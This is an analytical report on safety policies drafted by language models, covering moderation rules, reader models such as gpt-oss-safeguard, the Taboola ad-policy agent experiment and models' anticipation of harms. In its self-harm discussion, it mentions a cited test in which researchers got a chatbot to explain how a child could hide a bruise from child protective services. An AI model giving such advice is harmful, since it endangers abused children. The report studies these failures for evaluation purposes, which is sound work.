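# Safety policies drafted by language models: what they leave out and how to check them

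## What model-drafted safety policies are and what counts as a gap

A safety policy lists the harms a product must avoid and states what is allowed or forbidden. Specialists used to write these policies entirely themselves, but since about 2023 language models have written part of them, often the first draft. Such a draft involves two organisations. The vendor trains the model and sells or releases it. The deployer builds a product on the model and is responsible for how people use that product. The deployer issues the policy under its own name, though the vendor's model may have written most of it.

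In this report, "model-drafted safety policy" covers three kinds of document. The examples below are for Shedlend, an invented app that neighbours use to lend each other tools. Its chatbot writes the listings and explains how to use a saw or a sander.

| Document | Contents | Two lines from Shedlend's |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The harms a product could cause, usually with their likelihood and severity | The chatbot gives wrong advice on a chainsaw and a borrower is hurt. Likelihood low, severity high. |
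| Moderation rules | Rules that decide which content a product accepts, produces or removes | Remove listings for firearms, ammunition and fireworks. Allow axes and saws if the listing states their condition. |
| Threat model | Who might attack or misuse a system, by what route, against which asset, and what would stop them | A thief joins under a false name, borrows costly tools and sells them. Identity checks and a deposit protect the lenders' property. |

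Product teams usually fill in the risk assessment, often on a ready-made form. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of practitioners reluctant to do responsible-AI work, cites Microsoft's impact assessment template as one of many such forms and notes that researchers have begun to build language models into these tools. Security engineers write threat models. Policy specialists write moderation rules, which are long on the largest platforms because thousands of reviewers in different places have to reach the same decision. *Policy Models*, a guide from the trust and safety professional association TSPA, puts Facebook and YouTube in that group. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's.

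Small deployers cannot pay for 26,000 words of expert writing, and large ones prefer not to. *Artificial intelligence in the compliance function*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that the companies it surveyed use AI in their compliance departments mainly for efficiency and cost savings. White & Case's *2025 global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025) found that 83% of the 168 respondents who already used AI in compliance or investigations used it for risk assessments. That figure covers any kind of help, from summarising a file to writing the document. In the related field of internal audit, Gartner (2026) measured drafting specifically and found that 60% of respondents used AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports.

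Besides money, another reason to draft policies with a model is that precise rules are hard to write. OpenAI says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams often struggle to turn a safety goal into rules a system can apply, which leaves gaps in protection. A model can also improve the result. In *Privy* (2025), 24 practitioners wrote privacy impact assessments, half with a tool built on a language model and half with a template version of the same tool. Privacy experts rated the assessments from the language-model group higher. A person worked on every assessment, so the experiment supports drafting with a model's help but doesn't show how good a draft is when the model writes it alone.

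### From finding ambiguities to writing the whole policy

In the first well-known proposal, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), the model helps refine a guideline that people have already written, a much smaller job than drafting one. Policy experts label a small number of examples using the guideline. GPT‑4, then the company's leading model, labels the same examples using the same guideline, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT‑4 for its reasoning, look for the unclear definition behind the difference and rewrite it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI said this cut the time needed from "months to hours". Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that GPT‑4 was worse at moderating content than experienced people but better than lightly trained ones.

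Suppose the team runs this loop on Shedlend's guideline, which bans weapons. The experts label a felling axe as allowed, GPT‑4 labels it as banned, and the experts see from the disagreement that "weapon" needs a definition. But if nobody on the team has thought of tools that the manufacturer has recalled, the guideline has no rule about them, the examples probably include none, and no disagreement turns up. The loop helps clarify existing rules but can't reliably find missing ones.

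In 2023, OpenAI already hoped that models could identify harmful content from a high-level description and so lead to policies on "entirely new risk areas". In the same post, it distinguished its loop from Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, by saying that Constitutional AI relies mainly on the model's own internalised judgment of what is safe. A model that writes the whole policy also relies on that judgment, because it has to decide which harms to list.

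Deployers usually get a full draft in one of three ways, which differ in what information the model is given. One is a bare prompt, in which the user names the product and asks for the document, and the model fills in everything else from its training. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses a similar method to create training data for a guardrail, a model that screens another AI system's inputs and outputs. A generator model receives little more than a category's title and whether the rules apply to users' messages or the system's replies. It lists the matters the category might cover, then writes several alternative descriptions, each of which must cover a different subset of that list. A second model applies the descriptions as rules.

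A fuller prompt includes the product's documents and perhaps a standard. Thorat and Ringenberg, in *Comparison of AI-assisted Policy Development Between Professionals and Students*, planned an experiment of this type in 2025. Participants would receive a detailed description of a fictitious company and the text of ISO 29147, the international standard for handling reports of security flaws. They would write a policy by hand, then write a ChatGPT prompt for the same task. The researchers intend to record which features of the company and the standard each participant includes in the prompt, which is useful because the model has to guess whatever the participant leaves out.

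The remaining way to draft a policy is with an agent, a model that works in repeated steps and uses tools such as a search engine. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote advertising rules from a one-sentence brief. Web search adds published conventions and recent cases, but not what the deployer keeps in its own files.

### When the policy text is the instruction

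Older moderation systems gave people several chances to fix gaps in a policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music service Spotify, describes the usual sequence. Experts wrote guidelines for human annotators, who tried them out on hypothetical and borderline cases and reported what was unclear. The annotators then labelled large numbers of examples, and engineers used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts content into permitted and forbidden. The classifier never received the policy. Annotators could report plainly harmful content that the guidelines had overlooked, and the volume of labelled examples evened out many individual mistakes.

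In what Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt, the deployer pastes the policy into a language model's instructions, and the model applies it directly. A model used this way is a reader model. In October 2025, OpenAI released two reader models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning. The developer supplies the policy at the moment of use and can change it without retraining the model. A game forum might write rules against posts about cheating, and a review site might write rules against reviews that look fake. Other groups have built similar models, including Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues in *DynaGuard* (2025).

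*LPG* (2026) defines the task formally, and the definition shows what happens when a policy omits something. Let *x* be the content and *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ} a policy of *k* items. The guardrail must return a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, the set *P*\* of items that *x* violates. If *x* violates none, *P*\* is empty and the verdict is "safe". Suppose someone lists a recalled nail gun on Shedlend, whose rules have no item on recalls. *P*\* is empty, so "safe" is the correct answer, and measuring how well the reader model follows the policy will not reveal a fault. A reader model might still object for reasons outside the policy, but a deployer can hardly rely on that. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy.

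Two experiments show how much a policy's text matters. Palla and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 playlist requests, which moderators had labelled, under successive versions of a policy, each with more facts and examples than the one before. Average accuracy rose with the added detail, though unevenly across categories. When they made the wording more elaborate without changing the content, accuracy was the lowest of all the styles they tried.

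Majumdar and colleagues gave several models 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, first with only the names and definitions of the forbidden categories, then with the reasons behind the policy, the detailed rules, or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised the F1 score by up to 25%. (F1 measures classification accuracy from 0 to 1, combining missed violations and false alarms.) So a model given a thin policy misses harms the policy does not mention and removes harmless posts when the policy lacks exceptions. The size of the gain in F1 is less certain than its direction, since people had judged only 27 of the posts harmful.

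A complete policy does not guarantee correct decisions either. Majumdar and colleagues also asked two models to cite the passages behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and 40.1% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was correct under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%.

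Policy writers also face pressure to keep policies short. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of third-party teaching notes on the model, suggests 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) as the best length, but notes that policies of about 10,000 tokens still give reasonable output. Cutting a draft to a few hundred words means choosing what to leave out. In Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, two former heads of safety teams at OpenAI and Meta write that policies need careful wording tailored to models, and that there are few best practices for doing this.

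### Coverage, and four ways a draft can fail

To call something missing, one needs a list on which it appears. An expert baseline is a policy or list by qualified people with which an auditor compares the draft. Coverage is the share of baseline items that also appear in the draft:

coverage = (baseline items with a match in the draft) ÷ (all baseline items)

Strict coverage counts only full matches, and relaxed coverage counts partial ones too. If Shedlend's safety team has listed 20 harms and the draft fully matches 11 and partly matches 4, strict coverage is 55% and relaxed coverage is 75%. Neither measure includes items that only the draft contains or harms that both lists miss, so a full audit's calculations have to account for these omissions.

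Measuring coverage works well for finding one kind of failure, a missing item such as the rule on recalled tools. Even then, the result depends on the baseline, and expert lists also leave things out. The policies for teenagers that OpenAI published in March 2026, with advice from Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. None of the six is about overreliance on the AI, which everyone.ai covers in a separate policy.

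A draft can also contain an item that is too vague to apply. "Remove listings for dangerous items" arguably covers a recalled nail gun, so a generous grader would count it as a partial match, but it gives a reader model no way to distinguish the nail gun from an ordinary chainsaw. OpenAI's 2023 loop was designed to address this problem. Giving the rule to two readers and comparing their decisions can expose the vagueness, though rules written by experts can fail the same test. When two models disagreed about a post under the full Bluesky policy, Majumdar and colleagues had two members of their team judge which decision was better. The two agreed only modestly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

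A draft can also include an item but rate it too low. Shedlend's draft might mention that a borrower can learn from a listing where a lender lives and when the house is empty, but call the severity minor. The item still counts toward coverage, but people who read the assessment will spend their time on something else. In moderation rules, the same mistake is a response that is too mild, such as a warning label where experts would remove the listing. An auditor can detect this mistake only if the baseline includes the experts' ratings as well as their list.

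The hardest failure to spot is an item that is correct in general but wrong for the product. A ban on blades is reasonable for many marketplaces, but it would remove many of Shedlend's listings. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a real example from forestry machinery. A model wrote a complete risk assessment and listed a mix of functions, use cases and physical parts of the system under "primary assets". Some standards allow physical parts or use cases under that heading, but IEC 62443, a standard for the security of industrial systems, reserves it for the system's core functions. None of the practitioners who took part considered the document trustworthy. OpenAI similarly offers its policies for teenagers as a starting point, because each application has its own risks and audience.

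A deployer first needs to know what drafts miss in any of these four ways. Another question is whether drafts for different products come out alike. Homogenization is the tendency of outputs written for different users or purposes to become similar. Palla and colleagues expect pressure towards it even when people write the policies. If models apply context-dependent rules badly, they argue, platforms may settle for standard ones, much as the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s made local stations conform to mainstream norms.

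The last question is whether a draft carries over the vendor's priorities. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that the vendor influences how a reader model applies even a finished policy, because models rank the vendor's instructions above the deployer's. When a model drafts the policy, the vendor's priorities could also influence which harms the policy lists.

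## Advertising rules written from a one-sentence brief

The most direct evidence on what a drafted policy leaves out comes from an experiment on the in-house ad policy of Taboola, a company that places advertisements on publishers' websites. The policy sets out which ads Taboola accepts. Wu and colleagues, from Taboola and the University of California, Los Angeles, built an agent called Deep Policy Research that writes moderation rules from a single sentence. They replaced sections of the policy that experts had written with the agent's versions and compared the two.

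### How the agent writes a policy

The agent starts from a brief, a one-sentence definition of the content the rules should cover. The brief for financial advertising described ads that make extreme or misleading claims, guarantees or unrealistic promises about cost, savings, income or risk. A research model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then repeats three steps for three rounds. Its only outside tool is Google Search.

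The model first reads a summary of the rules it has collected so far, which in the first round is just the brief, and writes search queries on whatever they do not yet cover well. The queries cover definitions, common edge cases, high-risk subtypes and signs a moderator could look for. The agent keeps the top results for each query.

Next, the model extracts rules from those results and must quote the exact passage that supports each one. In the finance run, one result was a page on misleading investment advertising in which the FMA, a financial regulator, warned that words such as "secured" and "guaranteed" can make an investment look safer than it is. The model turned this into a rule against using such words for an investment that is not low-risk. In a self-critique pass, the model then scores rules for relevance from 0 to 10, drops those that are off-topic or too general, and merges duplicates.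 Where two rules conflict, it gives priority to the one with more or better sources.

The last step of each round sorts the rules into sections. The model writes a keyphrase for every rule, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups similar keyphrases into 20 clusters. The model gives each cluster a title and a short introduction, then merges overlapping clusters. The resulting table of contents makes the policy readable, and the model uses it as a summary when writing the next round's queries.

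The agent looks for gaps by reading its own draft. Wu and colleagues followed a five-round run on rules against harassment. Over 74% of the final rules appeared in the first round, and the rounds after the second added only 8% more groups, so they settled on three rounds. More searches of the same kind therefore find little that is new, but this is weak evidence that the policy is complete, because a subject that neither the brief nor the search results mention never enters the summary or leads to a query.

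### Replacing one expert section

Taboola's policy has a section for each domain, or type of problem. The experiment used four domains: misrepresentative ads, problematic finance claims, exploitative images and offensive content. In each test, Wu and colleagues changed only the section for one domain. A reader model, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the whole policy with an ad's text and thumbnail image, and classified the ad as compliant or not. The reader model and the ads also stayed the same, so any change in F1 comes from the changed section.

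They tried five versions of each section: no text, the one-sentence brief, the experts' text, the agent's draft, and a shorter summary of the draft. In each cell of the table, the first number is the F1 score when the reader answered once, and the second is the score when the majority of ten answers decided. The averages and the last column are calculated from the published scores, and the last column uses only the single-answer scores.

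| Domain | No section | One-sentence brief | Experts' section | Agent's draft | Summary of the draft | Share of expert benefit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentative | 0.714 / 0.727 | 0.701 / 0.701 | 0.740 / 0.779 | 0.727 / 0.740 | 0.701 / 0.779 | 50% |
| Finance claims | 0.500 / 0.509 | 0.553 / 0.544 | 0.833 / 0.877 | 0.597 / 0.597 | 0.588 / 0.614 | 29% |
| Exploitative | 0.793 / 0.782 | 0.839 / 0.885 | 0.920 / 0.908 | 0.908 / 0.920 | 0.874 / 0.908 | 91% |
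| Offensive | 0.714 / 0.786 | 0.679 / 0.786 | 0.893 / 0.964 | 0.786 / 0.821 | 0.821 / 0.821 | 40% |
| Average | 0.680 / 0.701 | 0.693 / 0.729 | 0.847 / 0.882 | 0.755 / 0.770 | 0.746 / 0.781 | 45% |

The last column measures how much of the expert section's benefit the draft supplies:

recovered share = (F1 with draft − F1 with no section) ÷ (F1 with expert section − F1 with no section)

For the averages, this share is (0.755 − 0.680) ÷ (0.847 − 0.680), or about 45%. For finance claims, it is 0.097 ÷ 0.333, or 29%. The mean of the four domain percentages is 52%, but it weights misrepresentative ads, where the experts' own section adds only 0.026, as heavily as finance claims. Under majority voting, the average share falls to 38%, mainly because voting helps the reader more when the reader has the experts' text.

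With single answers, the brief alone recovers only about 8% of the draft's benefit, so most of that benefit comes from the agent's research. Exploitative images are a partial exception.

Wu and colleagues describe the result for misrepresentative ads more favourably, writing that the draft achieved 98% of the human policy's performance under majority voting. But the majority-vote scores give 95% (0.740 ÷ 0.779). The 98% figure fits the single-answer scores (0.727 ÷ 0.740). A high ratio is easy to reach in any case, because the reader gets 96% of the expert score on single answers with no section at all.

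The differences also rest on few ads. Every score for misrepresentative ads equals a whole number divided by 77 (0.714 is 55/77 and 0.779 is 60/77). The same pattern holds with 114 for finance, 87 for exploitative images and 28 for offensive content. These are probably the numbers of test ads, in which case each score is the share of ads that the reader classified correctly. On single answers, the draft would then be one ad behind the experts in each of the misrepresentative and exploitative sets, and three behind in the offensive set. In finance it would be 27 behind, which is the only gap too large to attribute to a handful of ads.

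The test was also easier than a deployer's real task because the agent didn't have to decide which sections an advertising policy needs, such as one on finance. The four briefs summarise sections that Taboola's experts had already written, and the rest of the expert policy stayed in place. The experiment can therefore show missing rules within a known category, but not that a whole category is missing.

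### Why finance failed and exploitative images did not

Under majority voting the draft scored 0.597 on finance claims, against 0.877 for the experts. On exploitative images it scored 0.920, against 0.908.

A low F1 can have causes other than the policy text. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe two: the reader model may misapply a clear rule, or the labels that count as correct answers may be inconsistent or wrong. Neither can explain most of the finance gap, because the same reader reached 0.877 against the same labels once it had the experts' section. The draft's length is a more plausible cause. The reviewers' rating counts imply that the finance draft had about 163 rules, roughly three times as many as the exploitative draft, and a reader model may miss rules in a long text. But the summary of the finance draft did about as well as the full version, so the main problem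 was probably missing content.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to compliance language and disclaimer patterns that are specific to the organisation and hard to find on the open web. They print expert rules for the exploitative and offensive domains, but not for finance. Taboola's public rules for advertisers give an idea of what such rules contain, though they may differ from the section in the experiment. Taboola's *Restricted Content, Products, and Services* bans "low risk" language anywhere in a campaign for a financial product. It also bans specific dollar amounts and customer testimonials, even when they are true, and unrelated pictures of yachts, cars and other signs of wealth. It allows pictures of money and investment charts.

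An ad for a savings account might truthfully call the account low-risk and quote a real customer who earned $400 in interest. The draft's rule on risk language wouldn't prohibit this ad, because that rule applies only when the investment is not low-risk, but Taboola's public rules provide three reasons to reject it. The brief covered extreme or misleading claims, and this ad makes neither, so an agent could follow the brief perfectly and still miss the company's rule.

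Tai and Li propose a review that would separate these cases. For each pattern of errors, a person reads five to ten of the misclassified documents and checks what the written rules support. Some errors come from ambiguous or contradictory wording, which an editor can fix. Others need a new criterion that the existing definition does not determine. For example, clarifying a ban on misleading earnings figures will not produce a ban on truthful ones, so someone at the company has to decide whether to add it.

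Other finance rules are even more specific. Realize's *Policy FAQ*, a guide for users of Taboola's advertising platform, covers contracts for difference, which are high-risk bets on price movements. Advertisers must state the percentage of users who lose money, starting no lower than 65%, and may target only listed countries. The reader in the experiment saw an ad's text and thumbnail but not the linked page, so it had little chance to apply rules like these. They would matter in real use, so the draft's shortfall on finance could be larger there than the scores suggest.

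At least some of this language is on Taboola's public help pages. The brief did not name the company, so the agent had no particular reason to look there. Adding the deployer's name and existing documents to the brief might narrow the gap with almost no extra effort, though the experiment did not test this.

The brief for exploitative images was much more informative. It named death, disasters, injuries and sensitive groups, which are among the main subjects of the expert section. Given that sentence instead of the expert section, the reader scored 0.885 under majority voting, about two ads short of its score with the experts' text. The person who wrote the brief therefore deserves a good deal of the credit for the draft's success in this domain.

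### What the rules look like side by side

Wu and colleagues match several of the draft's rules with their closest expert counterparts. The table paraphrases four of these pairs.

| Subject | Expert rule | Closest rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Car crashes | No images that strongly suggest a life-threatening or severe impact. Heavy damage is acceptable if people have only minor injuries. Cartoons are fine. | Exploitative ads may use images of fatal car crashes to promote a message, even if the crash has nothing to do with it. |
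| Dead celebrities | No images of known personalities who died in the last six months. | Exploitative ads may use a dead celebrity's image for financial gain. |
| Gore | No gory or repulsive images. | An ad can be offensive if it has graphic or disturbing content, such as violence against animals. |
| Religion | No culturally or religiously insensitive language or images. | Religious references can be offensive if people perceive them as mocking or disrespectful. |

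The subjects correspond well enough that an auditor measuring relaxed coverage would probably count all four as matches, but the draft's rules give a moderator less help in reaching a decision. If an insurance company submits a picture of a badly dented car with the driver standing beside it, talking calmly on the phone, the expert rule allows the picture because the people are unhurt. The draft's rule covers fatal crashes and gives no guidance on this one. The experts' six-month limit also allows a perfume ad with a film star who died twenty years ago, whereas the draft has no time limit and might lead a moderator to reject the ad.

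Many of the expert rules include exceptions of this sort. Ads may show coffins, urns and tombstones but not catastrophic scenes, and a bandage but not an open wound. A headline may describe a disaster that a picture could not show. Taboola's *Prohibited Content, Products, and Services* gives paired examples of acceptable and prohibited ads. An ad may not guarantee a profit on a property investment within a year, but it may be acceptable to call a profit likely if the ad adds that there are no guarantees and that investments can be risky. In the test by Majumdar and colleagues, the detailed rules that made models flag far fewer Bluesky posts also included exceptions.

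The draft's wording also has a logical weakness. "Exploitative advertisements may use images of fatal car crashes" describes a feature that an exploitative ad might have, but a moderator who sees that feature needs to know whether it makes the ad exploitative. The paper prints eight advertising rules from the drafts, and only the finance rule about risk language is a plain prohibition. The rest describe what bad ads "may" do or what "can" count as offensive.

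The agent's instructions probably encourage this style. The prompt for scoring relevance assigns low scores to rules in the wrong format, and its example of a wrong format is a rule "asking for an action when the research is about definition". Each brief was a definition, and a rule that begins "Must not use" prescribes an action, so the filter may well have removed rules written the way Taboola's experts write them. A deployer could easily change that line of the prompt.

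It is hard to tell how much harm the wording does in practice. The exploitative draft matched the expert section despite its repeated "may", so GPT-4o evidently treated descriptions of bad ads as grounds for rejection. Any harm would show up on borderline ads, but a set of 87 ads cannot include many of each kind. The expert rule on religion is also at least as vague as the draft's.

Some expert rules concern subjects that a general search would be unlikely to reach. Taboola's experts ban images of marijuana leaves under exploitative content, along with dating ads aimed at a specific ethnicity or religion. The offensive section bans realistic false teeth shown without context and sensationalised stories about the Amish. These rules look like responses to particular campaigns that caused trouble. Wu and colleagues do not report how much of the expert policy the drafts cover, and their printed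 comparison includes only draft rules that have an expert counterpart. The full drafts might therefore touch on some of these subjects, although nothing in the briefs suggests them.

### What the reviewers' ratings measured

Three senior content reviewers from Taboola's field rated every rule in the drafts from 0 to 2 for clarity, relevance and usability. Clarity meant a moderator could easily act on the rule, and relevance meant the rule belonged to its domain rather than another. A 2 for usability meant the rule should appear in the company's internal policy. The table shows their average ratings beside the results of the substitution test. The number of rules is the number of ratings divided by three.

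| Domain | Rules | Clarity | Relevance | Usability | Agreement on usability (κ) | Expert benefit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance claims | 163 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.64 | −0.13 | 29% |
| Exploitative | 51 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.57 | 0.58 | 91% |
| Offensive | 77 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Misrepresentative | 51 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 50% |

Finance has the highest ratings on all three scales but the worst result in use. The paper gives its average usability rating as 1.69, but this report uses 1.64, calculated from the published counts of 0s, 1s and 2s. A single rating typed as 22 instead of 2 would produce both the paper's average and its standard deviation.

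The reviewers also disagreed about the finance rules more than about any others. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P̄ is the share of rater pairs who gave the same rating to the same rule. Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how common each rating was. For the usability of the finance rules, P̄ was 0.530 and Pₑ was 0.583, so the reviewers agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Kappa was 0.04 for clarity and −0.14 for relevance. Wu and colleagues call agreement moderate to substantial overall, which is accurate for the other three advertising domains but not for finance. Each reviewer rated most of the finance rules highly, but they gave low marks to different rules, so the high average does not mean they agreed on which rules Taboola should adopt.

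Even if the reviewers agreed perfectly, their ratings would not show the main problem, which is what the draft leaves out. They rated its rules one at a time, so a missing rule, such as a ban on truthful testimonials, would not lower any score. The ratings resemble what is called precision in web search, the share of returned results that are relevant. Coverage corresponds to recall, the share of relevant results that the search returned. A draft can do very well on one and badly on the other. Reviewers of Shedlend's moderation rules could give top marks to fifty sensible rules about blades, fuel and electrical safety without noticing that none of them mentions recalled tools.

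Length is a poor guide for the same reason. The finance draft was the longest of the four because the agent had plenty of public guidance on financial advertising to collect, and a manager who skimmed it would have found many pages of clear, relevant rules. The ratings are still useful for pruning. Of the 153 usability ratings for the misrepresentative draft, 53 were 0, meaning the reviewer thought the rule probably didn't belong in Taboola's policy.

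### The case for the drafts

A small deployer often has no expert section to replace, so the relevant comparison is with a bare definition or the output of a general-purpose research tool. The evidence on this comparison is more favourable. Wu and colleagues ran a second evaluation on a public OpenAI benchmark, which *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced alongside the company's moderation classifier. The agent started from the benchmark's one-sentence definitions and wrote policies for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. Two small reader models then applied the policies. The table gives average F1 across the five domains.

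| What the reader received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six labelled examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Policy from OpenAI's Deep Research | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Policy from Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

OpenAI's Deep Research is a general-purpose agent that searches the web and writes reports. In this test it used GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than Llama 3.3 70B. The simpler agent still did better on average, which suggests that requiring short rules organized into sections accounts for some of the improvement. In a separate test on harassment, section headings helped the Llama reader, while Qwen did equally well with a flat list. Using a smaller research model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave a similar improvement on harassment.

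Results in some domains differ from the averages. The paper's scores contradict its claim that the drafts beat the definitions and the examples in every domain for both readers. With the Llama reader, the draft on sexual content scored 0.910, against 0.916 for the definition and 0.923 for the examples. With Qwen, the draft on hate scored 0.811 and the definition 0.817. Harassment alone accounts for about three quarters of Qwen's average gain over the definition. OpenAI's agent did better than Deep Policy Research on violence with Llama and on harassment with Qwen. The evaluation included no expert-written policy, so the scores show that a draft is better than a sentence, but not how much a specialist would have added.

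Some of the rules behind these scores are plainly bad. One source for the sexual content policy was a student newspaper's report that sex offenders used words like "I" and "me" less, and words like "you" more, than the decoys they were writing to. The agent generalised this into a rule that messages with sexual content often have this pronoun pattern, but so do many ordinary messages. The violence policy warns about idioms such as "bite the bullet". The self-harm policy includes a rule about hiding injuries, and its source describes a test in which researchers got a chatbot to explain how a child could cover a bruise before a visit from child protective services. That advice is dangerous, but it concerns child abuse, not self-harm. All three rules got past the self-critique pass. The quoted passages at least make such errors easy to catch, since a reviewer can compare each rule with its source.

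The weak result for labelled examples also calls for some caution, because the readers were small models and saw only three safe and three unsafe examples, picked at random. Majumdar and colleagues gave newer models ten typical examples of each type of violation, plus ten safe posts. Google's Gemini 3.5 then scored 0.59 on random Bluesky posts, close to its 0.60 with the full written policy. A deployer with a good archive of past decisions might therefore do about as well without a drafted policy. However, using the examples instead of the written policy multiplied the labelling cost by 2.7 for Gemini 3.5 and by 32 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

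## Harms foreseen by models compared with harms reported in the news

The Taboola experiment could not test whether a model overlooks a whole category of harm, because the briefs supplied the categories. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) appears to be the first paper to measure systematically which categories models miss, using harms reported in the news as the baseline. The models it evaluates are old, with GPT-3 dating from 2020 and GPT-4 and Mistral-7B (a small model with public weights) from 2023.

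### How the comparison worked

The researchers collected English-language articles published between January 2020 and June 2023 that contained at least one of 40 AI keywords. They kept 91,930 articles from 266 outlets in 30 countries, though 64% of the articles came from American and Indian outlets. Of the 91,930 articles, 17,590 mentioned harms.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then wrote two texts about each of those articles. One summarised the harms, and the other described the technology, its users and its setting without mentioning anything negative. GPT-3.5 described Neuralink's device, for example, as a chip implanted in the skull to help people with disabilities walk, see and communicate. The researchers paired every harm with the description from the same article, which gave them 37,689 pairs, and set aside 514 of these at random as test cases.

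Two instruction-following models, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote one sentence describing a single negative impact for each test description. GPT-3 and the base version of Mistral-7B did the same task after fine-tuning (extra training) on 32,035 of the remaining pairs, so they had learned which harms the press links to which products.

A topic-modelling program sorted the harms reported in the news into ten groups by similarity, and the researchers named the groups. They then sorted the models' answers into the same ten groups by hand and compared the totals. They did not check whether a model named the harm that the press had reported for a given product, so the results describe only the range of a model's answers.

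### Plausible answers in familiar categories

The table shows six of the ten categories. In the other four, GPT-4's share was within three percentage points of the news.

| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
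| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The governance category covers missing regulation, a lack of accountability for how systems are built and tested, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The news sample had 37 such harms, and GPT-4 wrote 4. In Shedlend's risk assessment, a governance item might be that nobody at the company can explain why the chatbot gave a borrower dangerous advice, and nobody is responsible for correcting it.

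GPT-4 listed no harms in two smaller categories. News reports included ten harms under AI-generated content, a category that includes cloned voices, essays that plagiarism software fails to detect, and fake images that make it harder for police to find real victims of child abuse. They also included six under autonomous system safety, which covers crashes by self-driving cars and civilian deaths from drones.

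None of this showed up in the researchers' quality ratings. They judged 511 of GPT-4's 514 harms, or 99.4%, very plausible. The fine-tuned models scored lower, at 91.3% for GPT-3 and 95.7% for Mistral-7B, even after the researchers had discarded the outputs that were not harms (15% and 9% respectively). For the Neuralink chip, they rated Mistral-7B's suggestion of mind control only somewhat plausible, and GPT-4's suggestion that hackers could access people's private thoughts very plausible. GPT-4's suggestion was one of 122 privacy harms it wrote. A list of harms can therefore be plausible without being broad, as the Taboola reviewers' ratings also suggested.

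GPT-4 did worse on two other ratings. The researchers thought that 79% of the harms it described needed more explanation, although the limit of one sentence and 25 tokens (about 20 words) left little room for it. They also judged only 75% of its harms very relevant to what the technology does, the lowest figure of the four models, compared with 88% for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B.

Allaham and Diakopoulos also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the harms were spread across categories. Order the *k* categories from the one with the fewest harms, *n*₁, to the one with the most, *n*ₖ, and let *N* be the total:

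G = 2(1·n₁ + 2·n₂ + … + k·nₖ) ÷ (k·N) − (k + 1) ÷ k

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly harms are spread across categories. It is 0 when every category has the same number of harms and, with ten categories, 0.9 when one category has them all. It was 0.55 for GPT-4, 0.58 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.51 for the news. The difference is small because the press also concentrates on a few subjects. Societal, privacy and economic harms make up 68% of the news sample and 75% of GPT-4's answers. The coefficient doesn't show which categories are largest, so it would be the same if GPT-4's counts for privacy and governance were swapped.

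### Which gaps hold up

Chance cannot explain a split of 37 governance harms to 4, but differences in the smaller categories need more careful interpretation. If each harm about AI-generated content were equally likely to come from the news or from GPT-4, the probability that all ten would come from the news would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. For the six harms about autonomous systems, the probability would be 1 in 64, which is unremarkable when comparing ten categories.

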